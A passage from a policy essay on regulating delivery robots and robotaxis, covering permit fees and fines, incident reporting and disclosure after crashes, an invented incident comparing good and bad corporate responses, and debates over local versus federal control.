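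Few complaints can mean that people are content or that they don't know whom to call. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* quotes a city official in Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, as saying that complaints were infrequent. In Chicago, the petition's organisers publicised their own form and received hundreds of reports. The robots may behave better in Santa Monica, but a city can't tell from complaints alone unless every robot carries a phone number.

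### What a permit can require

The simplest permit rules need no data. The City of Auburn bans delivery robots from pavements less than five feet wide, which anyone can check with a tape measure. In 2017 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors limited pavement robots to testing under permit. Boston wants companies to carry insurance and to be able to lock down and remove their robots when the city tells them to. Rules like these prevent some conflicts, but they can keep robots off streets where the robots would cause no trouble.

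Other rules make operators pay for the space they use. West Hollywood's first pilot, in 2020, had no penalties. The city's new contract charges annual fees and imposes fines for breaking disability-access rules or entering prohibited areas. Serve and Coco must also share $4 of advertising revenue per robot per day. All the money goes into a fund for accessibility improvements, and the city expects to raise $40,000 to $80,000 a year.

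This gives something back to people who have to share their pavement with robots, but the programme was only three months old when Next City described it, and there is no evidence yet that it has reduced opposition. The city may also be tempted to keep badly behaved robots because it needs the income. Fines are better than advertising revenue in this respect because they rise when the robots misbehave, although a city could come to depend on them too.

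The size and form of the fee matter. Philadelphia considered a $1,000 surcharge, but an opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called it effectively a ban and recommended West Hollywood's model instead. Los Angeles is considering replacing its flat fee with a charge for each trip. A flat fee gives companies an incentive to send each robot out as often as possible, while a per-trip charge rises with their use of the pavement.

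Robots can also help cities find broken pavements. Washington, D.C., requires its only operator, Robot.com, to share such data, and the company says it recorded about 35,000 data points in a year. Cities don't appear to have made much use of this information. The one exception Next City found was in Los Angeles, which added three kerb ramps in Venice after Coco identified where they would help most. Pavement data also doesn't show how the robots behave, so it can't replace a record of blocked ramps.

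### After a breach

Under an NHTSA order, companies must already report the most severe crashes involving automated vehicles within five days. According to NHTSA's paperwork for the order, these include any crash that sends someone to hospital and any in which the vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, Consumer Reports objected that the revised order exempts some crashes and does little about underreporting.

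A deadline can't ensure that a report is complete, as Cruise's omission showed. An operator should therefore give regulators the full video and describe the worst part in words before they ask. Cruise's history is strong evidence that an incomplete account can make things worse. The evidence that candour lets an operator keep its permit is much weaker, and full disclosure can help anyone who sues the company.

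The public may need an early account too. Waymo said nothing for about three days after its car killed KitKat, and it declined to provide video, according to Mission Local (2025). If the company had released the footage itself, nobody could later have used it to contradict the company's account.

Stating the true cause has better experimental support, because people judge the same harm differently when they learn the reason for it. But this also gives operators an incentive to blame a faulty sensor for harm caused by a decision. Compensation worked well in one game with a robot, but the robot only offered points, so the effect of paying an injured pedestrian is unknown, though her medical bills are a good reason to pay her anyway.

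The operator should also halt the function that failed. If the fault is confined to that function, halting it removes the danger with less disruption than a full suspension. Before April 2026, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it had to ask Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. It can now limit a company's fleet size, area, hours or speed, among other things.

A company should have to prove that a repair works before it restarts service, since Waymo's first fix for construction zones failed. An independent test would take longer, but the company would find it harder to design the test around its own assumptions.

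### An invented incident

A delivery robot stops on a kerb ramp because a sensor has failed. A woman in a wheelchair can't get off the road, and a turning car clips her chair and sprains her wrist. The company's engineers had seen the same fault three times in the past month and had scheduled a repair for the next software update.

| Time | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|
| 8:11 | A remote worker moves the robot, speaks to the woman and calls an ambulance. | Nobody at the company notices. A passer-by drags the robot away after six minutes. |
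| 9:00 | The company stops every robot with the same sensor and phones the city. | A manager asks for a clip showing that the robot was stationary when the car hit the woman. |
| 11:00 | The company sends the city the full video and the three earlier fault records. | The company reports a "minor incident involving a third-party vehicle". |
| 14:00 | It publishes the cause and admits that it knew about the fault and kept the robots running. | It calls the incident isolated and blames the driver. |
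| 17:00 | It offers to pay the woman's costs without asking her to keep quiet. | It offers her money in exchange for silence. |
| Two weeks later | Wheelchair users test the repair while city officials watch, and the service restarts on two streets. | The whole fleet is running with new software when an employee leaks the fault records. |

Publishing the fault records is the good response, but it will hurt the company. Residents will learn that managers knew about the danger, and what looked like a performance error will become a norm breach. The city might suspend the permit, and it might be right to. But officials will have learned the most damaging facts from the company itself, which gives them some reason to believe the rest of its records.

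A company could easily get away with hiding a fault if nobody leaks the records. Suppose that disclosing the fault would cost the company $200,000 in lost business, while being caught hiding it would cost a permit worth $2 million. If the company cares only about money, it does better by hiding the fault whenever the chance of being caught is below 10%. A city can't rely on the company's good character, so it should make exposure more likely, for example by inspecting fault logs at random and protecting employees who report problems.

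### Would strict rules delay safer cars?

Stopping a service can lead to more deaths if the alternative is more dangerous. Republican congressman Gus Bilirakis makes this argument for autonomous vehicles in Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026), calling them a tool to save lives by reducing human error.

Waymo's figures show why the objection is serious. Over a distance in which human drivers would cause 100 crashes with injuries, its cars would cause 18. If a total ban returned all of that driving to people, it would add 82 crashes. If a tenth of the driving is on freeways and the cars have the same advantage there, a freeway ban would add only about eight. This is a rough estimate, since some passengers would take a train or stay at home, but it shows how many crashes a city or state can avoid by halting one function instead of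 a whole service.

Strict rules might even help robotaxis to spread. In a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, 61% of respondents said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. National polls showed no collapse in public trust after Cruise's collision, though the Assembly's paper predicts that poor regulation could cause one.

The objection is weaker for delivery robots. They may replace some car trips, but a week without them mostly means couriers deliver more of the meals.

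### Who should be able to refuse?

After KitKat's death, Jackie Fielder complained that companies were making choices that affected San Francisco's neighbourhoods "without our consent". Missy Cummings, a robotics expert at George Mason University who advises California, replied that county-by-county bans would be a "bureaucratic nightmare", but she thought counties should be able to request exemptions for particular areas. In 2024 a state senator had withdrawn a bill that would have let cities and counties issue their own permits for driverless cars.

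Some members of Congress want to move in the other direction. The SELF DRIVE Act would be the first federal law dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It would also override state laws on the subject. A House committee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, after Debbie Dingell, one of its two original sponsors, withdrew her support (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). National rules may not be simple either, because one House committee handles the operation of commercial vehicles and another handles vehicle design (Holland & Knight, 2026).

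Rules that vary from place to place harm some services more than others. A robotaxi can cross a county line during a single ride, so a state has good reason to set one standard for how it drives. A delivery robot rarely goes more than a few miles, so neighbouring cities can set different rules without making the service unworkable. A reasonable compromise for robotaxis would be statewide driving rules with local control over particular places and times. California already allows such local control during emergencies.

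Campaigners might lose a local vote. In GrowSF's last poll before KitKat's death, most San Francisco voters supported robotaxis. A vote might also fail to protect wheelchair users, who are most at risk but are a small minority in every city. They need a rule that keeps ramps clear even if most of their neighbours like the robots.

### Earning trust and managing opinion

An operator should fix a faulty machine before trying to restore its reputation, because a well-timed apology might lead people to trust a machine that is still faulty.

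The earlier calculation about apologies suggests asking, of anything a company does to earn trust, whether a careless company could do it just as easily. Any company can give its robots friendly names, buy residents lunch or put a joke on a bus shelter, but a careless one would find it much harder to publish every blocked ramp, let wheelchair users test its repairs or stop its fleet before a regulator insists. Some measures are both good publicity and useful. Coco's robots, for example, now send information about pavement obstacles to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people, which is useful if the information is accurate.

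Cities deciding whether to renew a permit for pavement robots can check both whether the robots still block ramps and whether residents still object to them. If approval ratings have risen but the robots still block ramps, the operator has improved only its image. If the ramps are clear and residents still object, they may want the pavement for themselves, in which case a better safety record won't resolve their objection.
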